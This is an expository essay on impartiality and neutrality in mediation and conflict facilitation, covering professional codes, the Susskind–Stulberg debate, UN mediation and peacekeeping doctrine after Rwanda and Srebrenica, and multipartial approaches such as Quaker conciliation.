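# Impartiality and neutrality in conflict facilitation

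## What impartiality and neutrality mean

Impartiality and neutrality are two standards for judging a third party that helps adversaries talk to each other. An impartial third party treats the sides even-handedly in the talks, whatever it thinks of the matter in dispute, while a neutral one has no preference about what the sides decide. Many mediators and scholars use the two words interchangeably, and those who separate them disagree about which one a third party needs.

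### Who the third parties are

A third party is any person or body outside the adversaries' delegations that helps them talk. The common roles differ in how much influence they give the third party over the result. A mediator helps the sides reach an agreement and may propose terms. A facilitator runs the discussion without proposing or pressing terms. A convener starts the dialogue, invites people, finds the money and sets the agenda, and may then run the meetings or hand them to someone else. In Wolters Kluwer's *Reflections On Neutrality*, a practising mediator describes how Andrew White, an Anglican priest in Baghdad, acted as a convener by bringing senior Iraqi Muslim and Israeli Jewish figures to Cyprus for several days of talks about peace.

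White's meeting fits the usual description of Track Two, unofficial dialogue between influential people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. The problem-solving workshop is a narrower format in which a small group from rival sides meets privately and unofficially to analyse their conflict with a facilitator. The participants cannot sign a treaty. The third party's influence comes from choosing whom to invite, which questions to ask and what to write in the summary.

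### Four meanings of "unbiased"

Someone who calls a third party unbiased may mean that it treats the sides fairly, or that it has no opinion on what they are arguing about. They may also mean that it has no tie to either side through nationality, alliance, funding, faith or friendship, or that it has no stake in the outcome, meaning nothing of its own to gain or lose. An invented dispute shows how a third party can have some of these qualities without the others.

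Two states share a river. The upstream state is building a dam and wants to fill the reservoir in three years. The downstream state, whose farmers irrigate from the river, wants the filling spread over seven. Both agree to unofficial talks and need a facilitator.

One candidate for facilitator is a hydrologist who has argued in print for a seven-year schedule, so she is not neutral. She is still impartial, because in the room she gives the delegations equal time, circulates both sets of flow measurements, puts both schedules on the agenda and keeps her own opinion out of the discussion.

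A facilitator can be neutral on the substance of a dispute without being impartial between the parties. For example, a retired judge might facilitate talks on how fast to fill a reservoir. He has never thought about reservoirs and does not care how fast this one fills, but he enjoys the company of the upstream delegation's leader. He lets the leader overrun, cuts the other side short and shows the leader the draft summary a night early.

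The third candidate, a professor, has a tie to the downstream state because she was born there and still holds its passport. She has no stake in the outcome, since she left thirty years ago, owns nothing there, and will live the same life under either schedule. No one can tell from her passport whether she has a view or would be fair, though the upstream delegation may suspect that she favors the downstream side and would treat them unfairly.

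Finally, a consultant from a distant country has a stake in the outcome and no tie to either side. He has never worked for either government and knows nobody in either delegation, but he has invested his savings in a grain trader that will earn more if the downstream harvest shrinks.

A facilitator can have a stake in the outcome without favouring either side. If the consultant's fee depended on the two states signing an agreement, he would gain from any agreement, however lopsided. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), the main American code, states that a mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result.

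These things often occur together in real disputes. People with a stake tend to form an opinion, which can affect how they chair a meeting. But a rule against one does not rule out the others. A ban on ties would exclude the professor and admit the judge, who would probably do more harm. A tie can also coexist with a duty of fairness. Ombuds, officials who handle complaints inside an organisation, often have an ethical obligation to be impartial even though one of the parties employs them, according to commentary on the Uniform Mediation Act (a model law for US states) published by the Maine Legislature. But according to the same commentary, people do not typically see a mediator employed by one party as impartial.

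The mediator writing for Wolters Kluwer separates "actual" from "accepted" neutrality. A mediator with views and preferences can still have actual neutrality, in his sense, as long as they do not prevent a fair process. This is close to what impartiality means here. Accepted neutrality is whether the parties see the mediator as neutral enough to do the job. He once had to disclose that he had personally sued an insurance company that was a party to his mediation, and nobody objected, including the insurer.

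The reverse also happens. Katsoris (2016), in *Does Nationality Influence Neutrality?*, attributes Palestinian distrust of George Mitchell, the US envoy to Israel and the Palestinians from 2009 to 2011, to the political relationship between the United States and Israel. She treats this as a problem of neutrality. In the terms above, the relationship is a tie, and it would have existed even if Mitchell had held no opinion.

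### The Red Cross principles

Some of the most widely known definitions of the two words come from humanitarian work, where they serve a different purpose than in conflict facilitation. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted seven Fundamental Principles in 1965, which include impartiality and neutrality as separate principles.

For the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, impartiality means helping people according to need, with the most urgent cases first, and making no distinction by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion. A side that suffers more can therefore receive much more aid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Movement's founding body, explains in *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1996) that the only thing it owes equally to each party is its willingness to serve.

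Neutrality means that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement may not take sides in hostilities or engage in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Its stated purpose is to keep "the confidence of all". *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (ICRC, 2015) explains that this confidence gives the Movement access to people who need help and allows it to continue dialogue with those who are fighting.

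This kind of neutrality concerns behaviour. In the 1996 commentary, the ICRC accepts that volunteers have opinions and even that they side emotionally with one party. It asks them to behave neutrally, not to "be" neutral. A volunteer who privately hopes that one army wins but never shows it has kept the principle, but is not neutral by the stricter definition, which requires having no preference.

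An organisation's ties to others fall under a separate principle, independence. For instance, a national Red Cross society may not take money on condition that it help only one political or ethnic group. The ICRC also warns that a society would find it very hard to stay neutral if the government appointed most of its leaders. It treats such a tie as a danger to neutrality rather than a breach of it.

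A facilitator does not distribute aid, so the Red Cross rule on impartiality gives little direct guidance on running a meeting. According to *It's all relative*, an article on the principles' legal character, the content of each principle depends on the source that binds the particular actor, so there is no fixed legal content for a convener to borrow. The idea that fair treatment can be unequal does apply to facilitation, and it also appears in the rules mediators have written for themselves.

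### Mediators' professional codes

These codes mostly govern divorces, commercial claims and similar private disputes. The British Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice for Family Mediators* (2025) comes closest to distinguishing conduct from preference. It requires mediators to be impartial between the participants, running the process fairly and even-handedly, and separately to be neutral about the outcome. The neutrality rule forbids them to impose a preferred outcome or steer people towards one, including by predicting what a court would do. A further rule bars them from having any personal interest in the outcome.

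This neutrality has a limit, because the code also requires the mediator to have particular regard to the welfare of any children and to encourage the parents to focus on the children's needs. A family mediator therefore has one commitment about the substance of the dispute, and must tell the participants about it at the start.

The *Code of Conduct for Mediators* of Milan's Camera Arbitrale defines neutrality differently, as having no direct interest in the outcome. It defines independence as having no personal or business link with a party, and impartiality as an attitude of not favouring one party over another. By this definition of neutrality, the hydrologist with her published opinion would count as neutral, and the consultant with his grain shares would not. The Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports that some people take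 neutrality to mean the absence of pre-existing relationships, in which case the professor would not be neutral.

Other texts do not separate the words. In the mediators' code of RICS, the British chartered surveyors' body, the rule under the heading "neutrality" requires "impartiality". The Council of Europe asks for processes that are "impartial, neutral and independent" without giving each adjective a separate meaning. North Carolina's *Standard 2* applies the duty of impartiality to "the issue in dispute" as well as to the parties, so the one word covers both ideas. Douglas (2008), in *Neutrality in Mediation*, found that impartiality and even-handedness are also generally accepted as synonyms for neutrality in the academic literature.

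The American Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and cover a mediator's ties and stakes under conflicts of interest. They have no neutrality rule, and the word "neutral" appears only in the name of a different procedure, neutral evaluation. Under a British consultation draft, the Civil Mediation Council's *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026), mediators should be impartial and independent and have no personal interest in the outcome. The draft does not mention neutrality.

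The International Mediation Institute, which certifies mediators worldwide, appears to be moving the same way. Its existing code includes neutrality among its principles, according to its page on the *Professional Conduct Assessment Process*. The consultation draft of its *Revised IMI Code of Conduct for Mediators* (2024) does not include neutrality among its twelve general principles. The draft's definition of impartiality concerns what a mediator shows "in word, action, or omission" and how that looks to a reasonable person. The draft also lets a mediator treat the parties differently where one of them needs support to make its own decisions, as long as the mediator does no more than necessary and guards against looking partial.

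In *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*, Gaffney sees a risk that a mediator who supports the weaker party in that way may lose both impartiality and neutrality. She discusses "multipartial" as an alternative description, which means being actively concerned for every side's interests rather than equally distant from all of them.

The table below lists the word that several of these texts use for each of the four things.

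| Text | Treatment of the sides | View on the substance | Tie | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Impartiality (aid by need) | Neutrality (behaviour only) | Independence | Voluntary service (no desire for gain) |
| Family Mediation Council | Impartiality | Neutrality | Conflicts of interest | Conflicts of interest |
| Camera Arbitrale | Impartiality | No definition | Independence | Neutrality |
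| American Model Standards | Impartiality | No separate rule | Conflicts of interest | Conflicts of interest |
| International Mediation Institute (draft) | Impartiality | No separate rule | Conflicts of interest | Conflicts of interest |

### Splitting neutrality in two

In *Mediator impartiality*, a chapter of a book on mediators' ethics, the legal scholar Omer Shapira (2016) argues that the word "neutrality" is too broad to show what a complaint is about, and he would drop it. Someone who questions a mediator's neutrality might mean that the mediator favoured one party, or that the mediator had an interest in the process or the outcome that conflicted with a party's. Shapira prefers to call the first a complaint about impartiality and the second a complaint about conflict of interest.

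Shapira adds that codes hardly use neutrality as a standard any more. This describes the American and international texts better than the European ones. The European Patent Office's *Benchmarking of the code-of-conduct provisions on conflict of interest and related principles* (2025) compared eleven dispute-resolution centres and found that several still use neutrality, typically within a provision on something else.

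Working mediators have not abandoned neutrality either. Douglas interviewed ten volunteers from a panel of more than a hundred at a government mediation service in Brisbane, and they clearly treated neutrality as a principle guiding their practice. They explained it more often as having no vested interest than as avoiding bias, and they linked this to the idea that the parties own the dispute and its solution. Ten self-selected people from one service cannot show what mediators in general mean by neutrality, but their answers suggest that the word still describes something they care about.

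Shapira's split makes the concepts clearer, since a party that complains of favouritism needs a different remedy from one that has discovered the mediator's shares. The split has no obvious place, though, for the hydrologist, who favours nobody and has nothing to gain but thinks that seven years is the right answer. The International Mediation Institute's draft comes close to covering her case. It counts a prior moral or religious duty "to act in a particular way in the mediation" as a source of conflicts of interest, but an opinion about reservoirs is not really a duty.

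People in the field hold four positions on whether a third party should be neutral, impartial or openly partial. Defenders of neutrality, such as Stulberg (2012) in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, want a third party with no preference about what the sides decide. Others ask only for even-handedness and let facilitators hold open commitments. The United Nations takes a similar view, telling its mediators that impartiality is not the same as neutrality. Advocates of the insider-partial mediator prefer someone from within the conflict, whom the sides trust because they know that person's relationships. Some scholars defend the biased mediator, whom the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines as having a preference on the disputed issue. They think a third party that leans towards one side can sometimes achieve what a detached one cannot.

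## The case for facilitators with no view on the substance

The political scientist Oran Young made an early and influential case for neutrality in *The Intermediaries* (1967), where he examined how an outsider could help end an international crisis without violence. His examples centred on the UN Secretary-General and possible clashes between the United States and the Soviet Union. In his view, a third party has a meaningful role only if both adversaries believe it has nothing to gain from helping either of them. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, quotes him as placing impartiality "at the heart of successful intervention in many situations". According to Lee, scholars rarely challenged this idea until Saadia Touval described biased mediators who had succeeded.

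Young calls his condition "impartiality", but it requires that the third party have no stake in the dispute, or at least that the adversaries see none. A third party with an opinion on the dispute could still meet it. Defenders of neutrality want to rule out the opinion as well, because someone who wants a particular result also gains something if it happens.

### What neutrality is supposed to do

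Adversaries hide their priorities from each other, since a side that reveals what it would give up will probably have to give it up. A third party that hears the truth from both can look for an overlap that neither side can see. McCrory's *Environmental Mediation* quotes the legal scholar Lon Fuller, who describes each side giving the mediator a fairly candid account in a separate meeting. The mediator then uses both accounts to guide the negotiation without disclosing the details too early.

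Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, describes a party that keeps pressing a demand because of internal divisions that it does not want the other side to discover. The party tells the mediator about them. The mediator then argues in front of everyone that the demand should be dropped, which lets the party give it up without losing face. Stulberg thinks a party would be much more careful with a mediator who was not neutral, because it would have to calculate what to reveal, as it does with its opponents.

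A promise of confidentiality does not fully solve this problem, because it stops a mediator from repeating a secret but not from using it. In the hypothetical dispute over filling a reservoir, a facilitator who favours seven years might learn in private that the upstream state could accept six. She could keep that to herself and still prevent the talks from considering any shorter schedule.

Neutrality is also supposed to keep the agreement in the parties' hands. Stulberg's mediator can be forceful, but he argues about what a party can get, not what it deserves. In one of his examples, a union wants five more days of holiday for everyone. The mediator points out that 21 of its 33 members already have 33 days off a year and that the employer wants more working time, not less. He suggests that the union concentrate on a smaller request, taking the day after Thanksgiving off and making up the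 hours later. He never calls the holiday demand unreasonable, so the union can ignore his advice without defying a judgment. Stulberg somewhat weakens the claim that the agreement belongs to the parties by listing "scapegoat" among the mediator's functions, since negotiators can tell their own people that the mediator forced the terms on them.

Neutrality matters even more to a third party without power. A mediator who cannot punish or pay the parties, or order them to attend, can work only while both sides want him there. Gerald Cormick, one of the first environmental mediators in the United States, and his co-author Patton warn, in a passage McCrory quotes, that a mediator who seems beholden to one interest group loses credibility and makes people distrust mediation itself.

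The last argument is that mediators make many small procedural decisions that can affect the result, such as the order of the agenda. In Stulberg's labour example, the employer has changed its corporate name and wants to update it in seventeen clauses of the contract. A mediator who starts there gets seventeen agreements almost immediately. He can then move on to rules about giving notice, which require only small concessions, and leave pay and hours until later. By then, a party that walks out will lose everything it has already settled.

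The parties tolerate this because they think the mediator wants an agreement and does not mind which one. If the union knew that he favoured the employer's plan for a longer working week, it might ask why he had delayed discussing hours until it had so much to lose. Stulberg raises similar questions about meeting times, since a mediator with a preference could schedule meetings when awkward people cannot come. A party can have these suspicions even if the mediator has done nothing wrong. Researchers have used transcripts to study whether mediators' views actually affect how they run meetings.

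The arguments about disclosure and procedure depend on what the parties believe, so neither applies to a facilitator who hides a preference well. But a preference is hard to hide through months of private meetings, and a party that discovered one late would probably distrust every earlier decision.

A mediator with no view on the substance can still know the subject. McCrory notes that the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service hires people who have represented unions or employers, and does not regard their background as a threat to their neutrality. Cormick, however, reports that in his organisation's experience, mediators who are experts on the issue may be less effective because they rely on their own assumptions instead of letting the parties teach them.

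### Who needs to be neutral

Thomas Princen, in *Intermediaries in International Conflict* (1992), distinguishes "principal" mediators from "neutral" ones. A principal mediator has its own interests in the conflict and the resources to bargain over them. It can offer aid, threaten to withdraw support or join one side against the other. The United States played this role between Egypt and Israel, and as Lee notes, both countries received American military and economic aid after their 1979 peace treaty. A neutral mediator has no interest in the disputed issues and nothing to bargain with, so it can only change how the parties deal with each other, for instance by carrying messages or giving them a private place to talk. Princen's examples include the Vatican, which mediated between Chile and Argentina over the Beagle Channel. According to Lee, the two countries had rejected the United States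 as mediator.

This distinction means that only third parties without power need to be neutral. Egypt did not need to think Washington was neutral, because it wanted what Washington could deliver. Parties to a conflict don't have that reason to work with a university or a small foundation. Most facilitators and most conveners of Track Two talks also lack such power, so the case for neutrality applies fully to them.

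Princen's two types do not cover every facilitator. A small religious group might have no money or influence and still have strong public views about a war. The argument from weakness implies that the group would fail as a facilitator unless the parties trusted it for some reason other than detachment.

### The Susskind–Stulberg debate

The best-known debate about mediator neutrality took place in a single issue of the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) argued that people who mediate disputes over dams, power plants and land should be accountable for the quality of the agreement. Stulberg replied that anyone with this responsibility would no longer be a mediator.

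Susskind began by comparing environmental disputes with American labour disputes. In labour disputes, the law establishes who the parties are, and the union must represent every worker in the bargaining unit. The same people will usually negotiate again in a few years. It therefore makes some sense for a labour mediator to leave the content of the agreement to the parties. In environmental disputes, no such rules determine who takes part, the talks usually happen only once, and the damage can be permanent. If the mediator counts any agreement that pleases the parties as a success, the parties can pass the harm on to neighbours or people not yet born.

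Susskind wanted environmental mediators to consider how an agreement would affect people without representatives, what precedent it would set, and what long-term side effects it might have. He also wanted them to look for gains the parties had missed. He thought a mediator should probably withdraw if a party wanted terms that were unjust to someone outside the negotiation.

Susskind examined three cases in which the negotiators were satisfied. In Washington State, two mediators chose ten people to negotiate over a flood-control dam on the Snoqualmie River. The plan gave farmers flood protection and environmentalists limits on development, and all ten negotiators supported it. But Susskind expected the limits to push development into other parts of the Seattle region, and he was not sure anyone had properly considered the residents there. At Brayton Point in Massachusetts, a mediator spent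 eleven months helping a power company and its regulators agree to convert three generating units from oil to coal. They never seriously considered continuing with oil, and Susskind thought the change might worsen acid rain in the Northeast.

The third case, Foothills, caused most of the argument. The Denver Water Board wanted to build a dam and a water treatment plant, which environmentalists and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed. The board refused mediation until a congressman, Tim Wirth, offered to mediate. Wirth had already written in support of the project, and the board assumed his involvement would help it. He brought the board, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers together for a session that started at ten at night and lasted until they had a deal. The board got its dam on the site it wanted, and its opponents got guaranteed water levels in the river, a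 stricter conservation programme and payment of their legal fees. Almost everyone involved thought Wirth's "clout" had been essential.

Stulberg accepted that Wirth had been effective but did not accept that he had been mediating. A congressman can make trouble in Washington for a party that does not cooperate, so he becomes, in effect, another party with whom the others have to negotiate. They might hide their fallback positions from him, or use the talks to get favours unrelated to the dam. Susskind does not entirely reject the description of the mediator as another party. Stulberg (2012) reports that Susskind prefers to call the mediator "n+1", where n is the number of stakeholders, instead of a "neutral intervener".

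Foothills is not a good test of Susskind's own proposal, though, because Wirth supported the project but did little to protect people who were absent. He brought in the local environmentalists after the main points were in place, and he wrongly assumed that one of them could speak for the rest. Water users and ratepayers had no chance to choose representatives. The case suggests that a powerful mediator with a preference can break a deadlock, but it gives no reason to expect him to look after outsiders.

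Stulberg's objections to the broader proposal do not depend on Wirth. He wrote that a mediator "cannot deal with absent parties", because mediators do not know who those parties are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. To make sure that the parties had found the best possible deal, mediators would need to study every technical option and its effects on everyone, and nobody has given them the authority to block a deal that falls short. Settlements outside environmental disputes can also have lasting side effects. A wage settlement might hold back public transport and increase air pollution from cars, yet no one expects a labour mediator to prevent that. If mediation cannot protect the public interest in some kind of dispute, Stulberg would rather use another procedure than make the mediator responsible for protecting it.

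He compared Susskind's mediator to a philosopher-king. He accepted that the parties could knowingly hire one, as long as the mediator explained the role at the start, but he thought this person would be more like an expert adviser. To that extent the two men were arguing about what to call the job. Susskind also wanted people to be able to sue mediators who neglected their responsibilities. McCrory, writing in the same issue, feared that changes of this kind would discourage qualified people from doing the work.

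Susskind admitted that mediators who intervened more forcefully might find it hard to keep the parties' trust and the appearance of neutrality. But he claimed that they could not otherwise meet their responsibilities to the wider community.

### A settlement that harms someone else

Suppose the two river states agree to fill the reservoir quickly, but only in winter, when the downstream farmers do not need the water. Both delegations are delighted. However, a fishery at the mouth of the river depends on the winter flow and will collapse without it. The fishing communities belong to a minority that neither delegation represents.

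Stulberg does want mediators to ask about outsiders who can block an agreement, but these communities have no such power. When parties agree on something wrong, such as a racially discriminatory hiring policy, he says the mediator should press them on whether the plan is legal and whether they would accept its principles as rules for everyone. The mediator should also ask whether their constituents and the authorities will accept the plan, and whether it is in the parties' own interest. If they still want to go ahead, the mediator can withdraw, but Stulberg considers this a personal moral decision, not part of the mediator's role. By then the delegations have their terms and can sign without the mediator, so withdrawing does not prevent the fishery's collapse.

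Susskind's mediator would raise the fishery early and try to find someone to represent the people who depend on it, which could save the fishery. But if no representative can come, she has to guess what they want, and they may disagree among themselves about whether to accept compensation. The upstream delegation might also suspect her of using the fishery as an excuse to slow down the filling, and tell her less or ask for a different mediator. She cannot impose anything, so she can help the fishing communities only while both delegations are willing to work with her.

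Both approaches would work better if someone had invited the fishing communities. Harder (1995) points out that courts have rules about who may bring a case, while in mediation the stakeholders and facilitators decide for themselves who takes part. This is a problem for Stulberg's claim that a mediator cannot deal with absent parties. He accepts that in disputes without an established procedure, the mediator often starts the process and contacts the parties. On the Snoqualmie, the mediators chose all ten negotiators. Anyone who makes that choice also decides who will be absent, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some view about whose interests count. The difficulty is greater for a convener than for a facilitator who joins after the participants have been chosen.

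One partial solution is to protect outsiders through a separate process. At Brayton Point, public hearings ran alongside the private negotiations, so people could object without relying on the mediator to speak for them. Another is to give mediators a single, specific duty that everyone knows in advance, like the British family mediators' duty to consider the welfare of children. Neither does much to protect future generations. In *Building Consensus*, written after more than twenty years of environmental mediation, Susskind still leaves open whether they need proxies to represent them.

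### Recent criticism and what defenders can concede

Many recent critics think that neutrality protects whoever is already stronger. Aytekin (2025), in *The Ethics of Neutrality in International Mediation*, argues that European mediators in the Bosnian war effectively endorsed battlefield gains by keeping an equal distance from the sides. Aytekin also says that giving Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization equal treatment in the Oslo talks ignored the inequality of the occupation. Aytekin proposes "context-sensitive neutrality", in which mediators in very unequal conflicts protect vulnerable groups and are open about their ethical commitments. The two cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they cannot show how often it occurs. Aytekin also uses "neutrality" to cover fair treatment, independence and equal distance, so much of the criticism applies to impartiality too.

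A defender of neutrality can accept much of this. Stulberg assumes that parties negotiate because they cannot get what they want alone. If one side can take what it wants, he can say that mediation was the wrong tool and that the weaker side needed a court, an ally or an army. That reply is consistent, but it does little to help a weaker side that has no other option.

Defenders of neutrality can also agree that everyone has opinions. A 2025 Kluwer Mediation Blog post questioning neutrality treats this as a serious objection and recommends that mediators disclose their biases. But Stulberg acknowledged in 1981 that everyone has preferences and moral commitments. He asked mediators to keep their personal judgments separate from their role, much as the Red Cross asks of its volunteers. *Neutrality in 2020*, a reply to his article, questions whether mediators today understand neutrality as he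 intended.

This concession makes neutrality more a matter of conduct, which brings it closer to impartiality. The main remaining difference is over views a mediator has made public. Stulberg thinks a public commitment to a particular outcome should disqualify a mediator, so the hydrologist who argued in print for a seven-year schedule would have to decline the job, even if she could chair the meetings fairly. The Kluwer post agrees that mediators should not champion an outcome, but it does not go as far as Stulberg.

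A defender can more easily accept a commitment to the law, since Stulberg's own mediator asks whether a proposed agreement is legal. In Civil Rights Mediation's *Did you ever have a need to strike a balance*, an American mediator recalls that he and his colleagues struggled for years with the word "neutral". They wanted the parties to comply with civil rights law, so they became more comfortable calling themselves impartial. Renaldo Rivera, another mediator interviewed by Civil Rights Mediation, made the same choice because he thinks real neutrality is impossible. He still tries not to advocate too strongly for one side, because a mediator seen as an advocate can no longer help the other party.

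## The case for even-handed facilitators with open commitments

The American civil rights mediators who stopped calling themselves neutral still thought they owed both sides fair treatment. Many international mediators likewise think a third party must run a fair process but may hold convictions about the dispute, as long as the parties know what those convictions are. The United Nations takes this position in its advice for mediators, and had already taken a similar one in its rules for peacekeepers.

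### What the UN asks of mediators

The main text is the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which the Secretary-General issued at the request of the General Assembly. It covers mediation by the UN, states, regional organisations and private groups.

The UN calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation, because a process that looks biased can keep the parties from making progress. It expects mediators to treat everyone fairly, to be able to talk to everyone who matters to the conflict, and to have no "material interest in the outcome". But it adds that impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality". Mediators, especially those who work for the UN, usually have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles, and they may need to tell the parties so.

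The UN's rule on amnesties shows how much this can matter. Suppose a government and a rebel army both want to sign a deal under which nobody will stand trial for anything done during their war. Stulberg's neutral mediator would ask whether the deal was legal and whether their own people would accept it, then leave the decision to them. A UN mediator has to tell them that the UN cannot endorse an amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross violations of human rights. They can still sign the deal, but without the UN's backing. The UN has no such objection to an amnesty for treason or rebellion, and often encourages one after a civil war.

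The UN also wants mediators to consult women's groups early and to encourage the parties to include women in their delegations. But it tells mediators not to advocate openly for international norms. A mediator can explain what the law requires, then arrange for local organisations to argue for it directly with the parties.

The ban on a material interest excludes people with a stake in the dispute, but the UN is more relaxed about ties to the parties. It advises organisations choosing a lead mediator neither to dismiss such closeness nor to assume that it helps. In the river dispute, the consultant with shares in a grain trader would have to withdraw, while the professor with a downstream passport could stay if both delegations accepted her.

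The UN's reasoning does not clearly extend to the hydrologist who has argued in print for a seven-year filling schedule. She has no material interest, but her opinion about reservoirs is not a universal principle, and nobody has given her a mandate to uphold it. Her opinion also favours one side's position, while the commitments the UN defends limit what any agreement may contain, whichever side benefits. Defending her as a facilitator therefore requires going further than the UN does and arguing that fair conduct is enough even when a facilitator holds such an opinion.

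### Duties that come with a commitment

As part of impartiality, the UN says mediators should tell the parties which laws and norms guide them. This partly answers Stulberg's worry that people will not confide in a mediator who has a preference, since a party that knows the mediator's commitments in advance can work out what is safe to say. But a general who expects to face a war crimes court will probably still tell a UN mediator less than he would tell someone with no view on prosecutions.

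Mediators should also refuse outside support if its conditions would affect the impartiality of the process. For example, a foundation might offer to pay for the river talks only if the organisers leave out the upstream state's engineers. The facilitator would have to turn the money down even if she privately thought the engineers were a nuisance.

The UN asks mediators to criticize the parties in public as little as possible, to be frank with them in private, and to avoid association with punishments that others impose. The last of these can be difficult for the UN's own envoys, because the Security Council may be imposing sanctions on the people they are trying to bring into talks. A private facilitator has an easier time, though she may have to stop writing newspaper articles about the dispute during the talks.

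Finally, mediators who feel unable to stay balanced should hand over to someone else. This rule relies on their own judgement, and a mediator who has slowly come to sympathise with one delegation may be the last to notice. For the rule to work, a convener would also need to ask each delegation, separately and more than once, whether the mediator still seems balanced.

None of these duties addresses the fact that a norm can apply equally to both sides and still burden one more than the other. The rule against amnesties mostly affects whichever side committed more atrocities. The UN acknowledges that the applicable law may differ between the parties, and that people within one society may interpret a norm differently. It argues that peace agreements are more legitimate and durable when they are consistent with international law, but it cites no evidence for this. A party that rejects the norm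 could reasonably see the mediator as having an agenda, even if she explains the norm politely.

### Peacekeeping after Rwanda and Srebrenica

The UN had separated impartiality from neutrality in peacekeeping more than a decade earlier, after two disasters.

When the genocide against the Tutsi began in Rwanda in April 1994, a UN force of about 2,500 was there to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel army. An independent inquiry for the United Nations (1999) found that headquarters had consistently applied the mandate so as to keep the force neutral, even as the country became more dangerous. In January 1994, the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, passed on an informant's warning of a plan to exterminate Tutsi and of a hidden store of at least 135 weapons. Headquarters decided that a raid was outside the mandate, and UN officials took the information to Rwanda's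 president instead.

After the genocide began, UN officials kept trying to restore the ceasefire between the two armies, as if the main problem were that the war had resumed. The United Nations inquiry called this a costly error of judgment and concluded that the UN's "neutral mediating role" was no longer adequate. It recommended that where a mission might face mass killing, its mandate state that traditional neutrality cannot apply.

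In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys. The UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on the massacre blames some of the UN's errors on "a philosophy of impartiality and non-violence wholly unsuited to the conflict". It also says that UN staff tended to assume both sides were equally at fault. The day before the town fell, they reported that Bosniaks had fired on a peacekeepers' position, when in fact the Serbs had.

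The two investigations describe much the same habit, but one blames neutrality and the other impartiality. Neither clearly shows what would have happened without it. The Rwanda inquiry named a lack of resources and political will as the overriding failure, and the Srebrenica report emphasises that the Security Council had created safe areas without a credible force to defend them. Peacekeepers with a different idea of impartiality would still have been short of ammunition in Kigali and of soldiers in Srebrenica. But the Rwanda inquiry thought 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, so how officials understood the mission's role probably made a difference.

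In 2000, a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, redefined impartiality as adherence to the UN Charter and to a mandate based on it. In its report, which the UN circulated with the *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000), the panel distinguished this from neutrality and from "equal treatment of all parties in all cases for all time", which it thought could amount to appeasement. The panel argued that if one party is clearly breaking a peace agreement, peacekeepers who keep treating all parties the same will be ineffective at best and complicit at worst.

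This definition also has problems. The panel applied it to "such operations", meaning the complex missions of the 1990s. *Impartial Use of Force in United Nations Peacekeeping* points out that this wording implies a different kind of impartiality for more traditional missions, which the panel never explained. Loyalty to a mandate is also not what most people mean by impartiality. If the Security Council told a force to defend one side, the force could obey and still be impartial in the panel's sense.

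The United Nations peacekeeping doctrine of 2008 brought "impartiality" closer to its ordinary meaning. Under the doctrine, peacekeepers should be impartial in their dealings with the parties, "but not neutral in the execution of their mandate". It compares them to a referee, who favours neither team but still penalises fouls. Before acting against a party, they should make sure they have solid grounds and can explain them to everyone, since even fair action will draw complaints. The doctrine is still in force, and the United Nations training text *Lesson 1.3 Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2024) describes it as the highest level of peacekeeping policy.

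The comparison with a referee suits peacekeepers better than facilitators. Football teams accept the rules before the match, and in most peacekeeping missions the parties have already signed an agreement that sets out what counts as a violation. Facilitators usually arrive before any agreement exists, and they can penalise the parties only by ending the meeting. The comparison does work for the ground rules of the talks. If both delegations have promised not to quote each other to the press and one of them does, an impartial facilitator should tell that delegation it broke the promise rather than scold both for the sake of balance.

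### Equal concern for both sides

The UN's mediators are committed to principles, while other third parties are committed to the people on every side of the conflict. Gaffney discusses this commitment to all sides, called multipartiality.

The idea dates back at least to 1908, when the German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote about how a third person changes a relationship between two others. He observed that the third person can be non-partisan either by standing above the opposing interests, untouched by them, or by being equally concerned with both. In a quarrel between two brothers, for example, a judge from another city is non-partisan because he is detached, while their mother is non-partisan because she loves them both and wants neither to be ruined.

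The mother has strong feelings about the outcome, so she is not neutral, and she would be horrified by a settlement that left one son with nothing. Both sons can accept her because her feelings favour neither of them. In family therapy, the psychiatrist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy turned a similar attitude into a method he called multidirected partiality. The therapist takes the side of each family member in turn, including absent members whom the therapy will affect. A mediator who worked this way would have some reason to think about the absent groups that Susskind wanted mediators to protect.

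The best-known examples in international conflict are Quakers. Mike Yarrow, a Quaker, published a 1978 study of their conciliation work between the two Germanies, between India and Pakistan, and in the Nigerian civil war of 1967 to 1970. He called their approach "balanced partiality". They listened to each side with sympathy and tried to see the conflict as that side saw it.

Quakers openly oppose war on religious grounds. During the Nigerian civil war, a small Quaker team that included the peace scholar Adam Curle travelled between the federal government in Lagos and the leaders of secessionist Biafra, carrying messages and explaining each side's fears to the other. Everyone they met knew that they wanted the fighting to stop. They could want this without favouring either side, although an early ceasefire would have suited the side that was losing ground. The case shows that both sides were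 willing to talk to facilitators with an open commitment, but it does not show that balanced partiality can produce an agreement, because the war ended with Biafra's surrender rather than a negotiated settlement.

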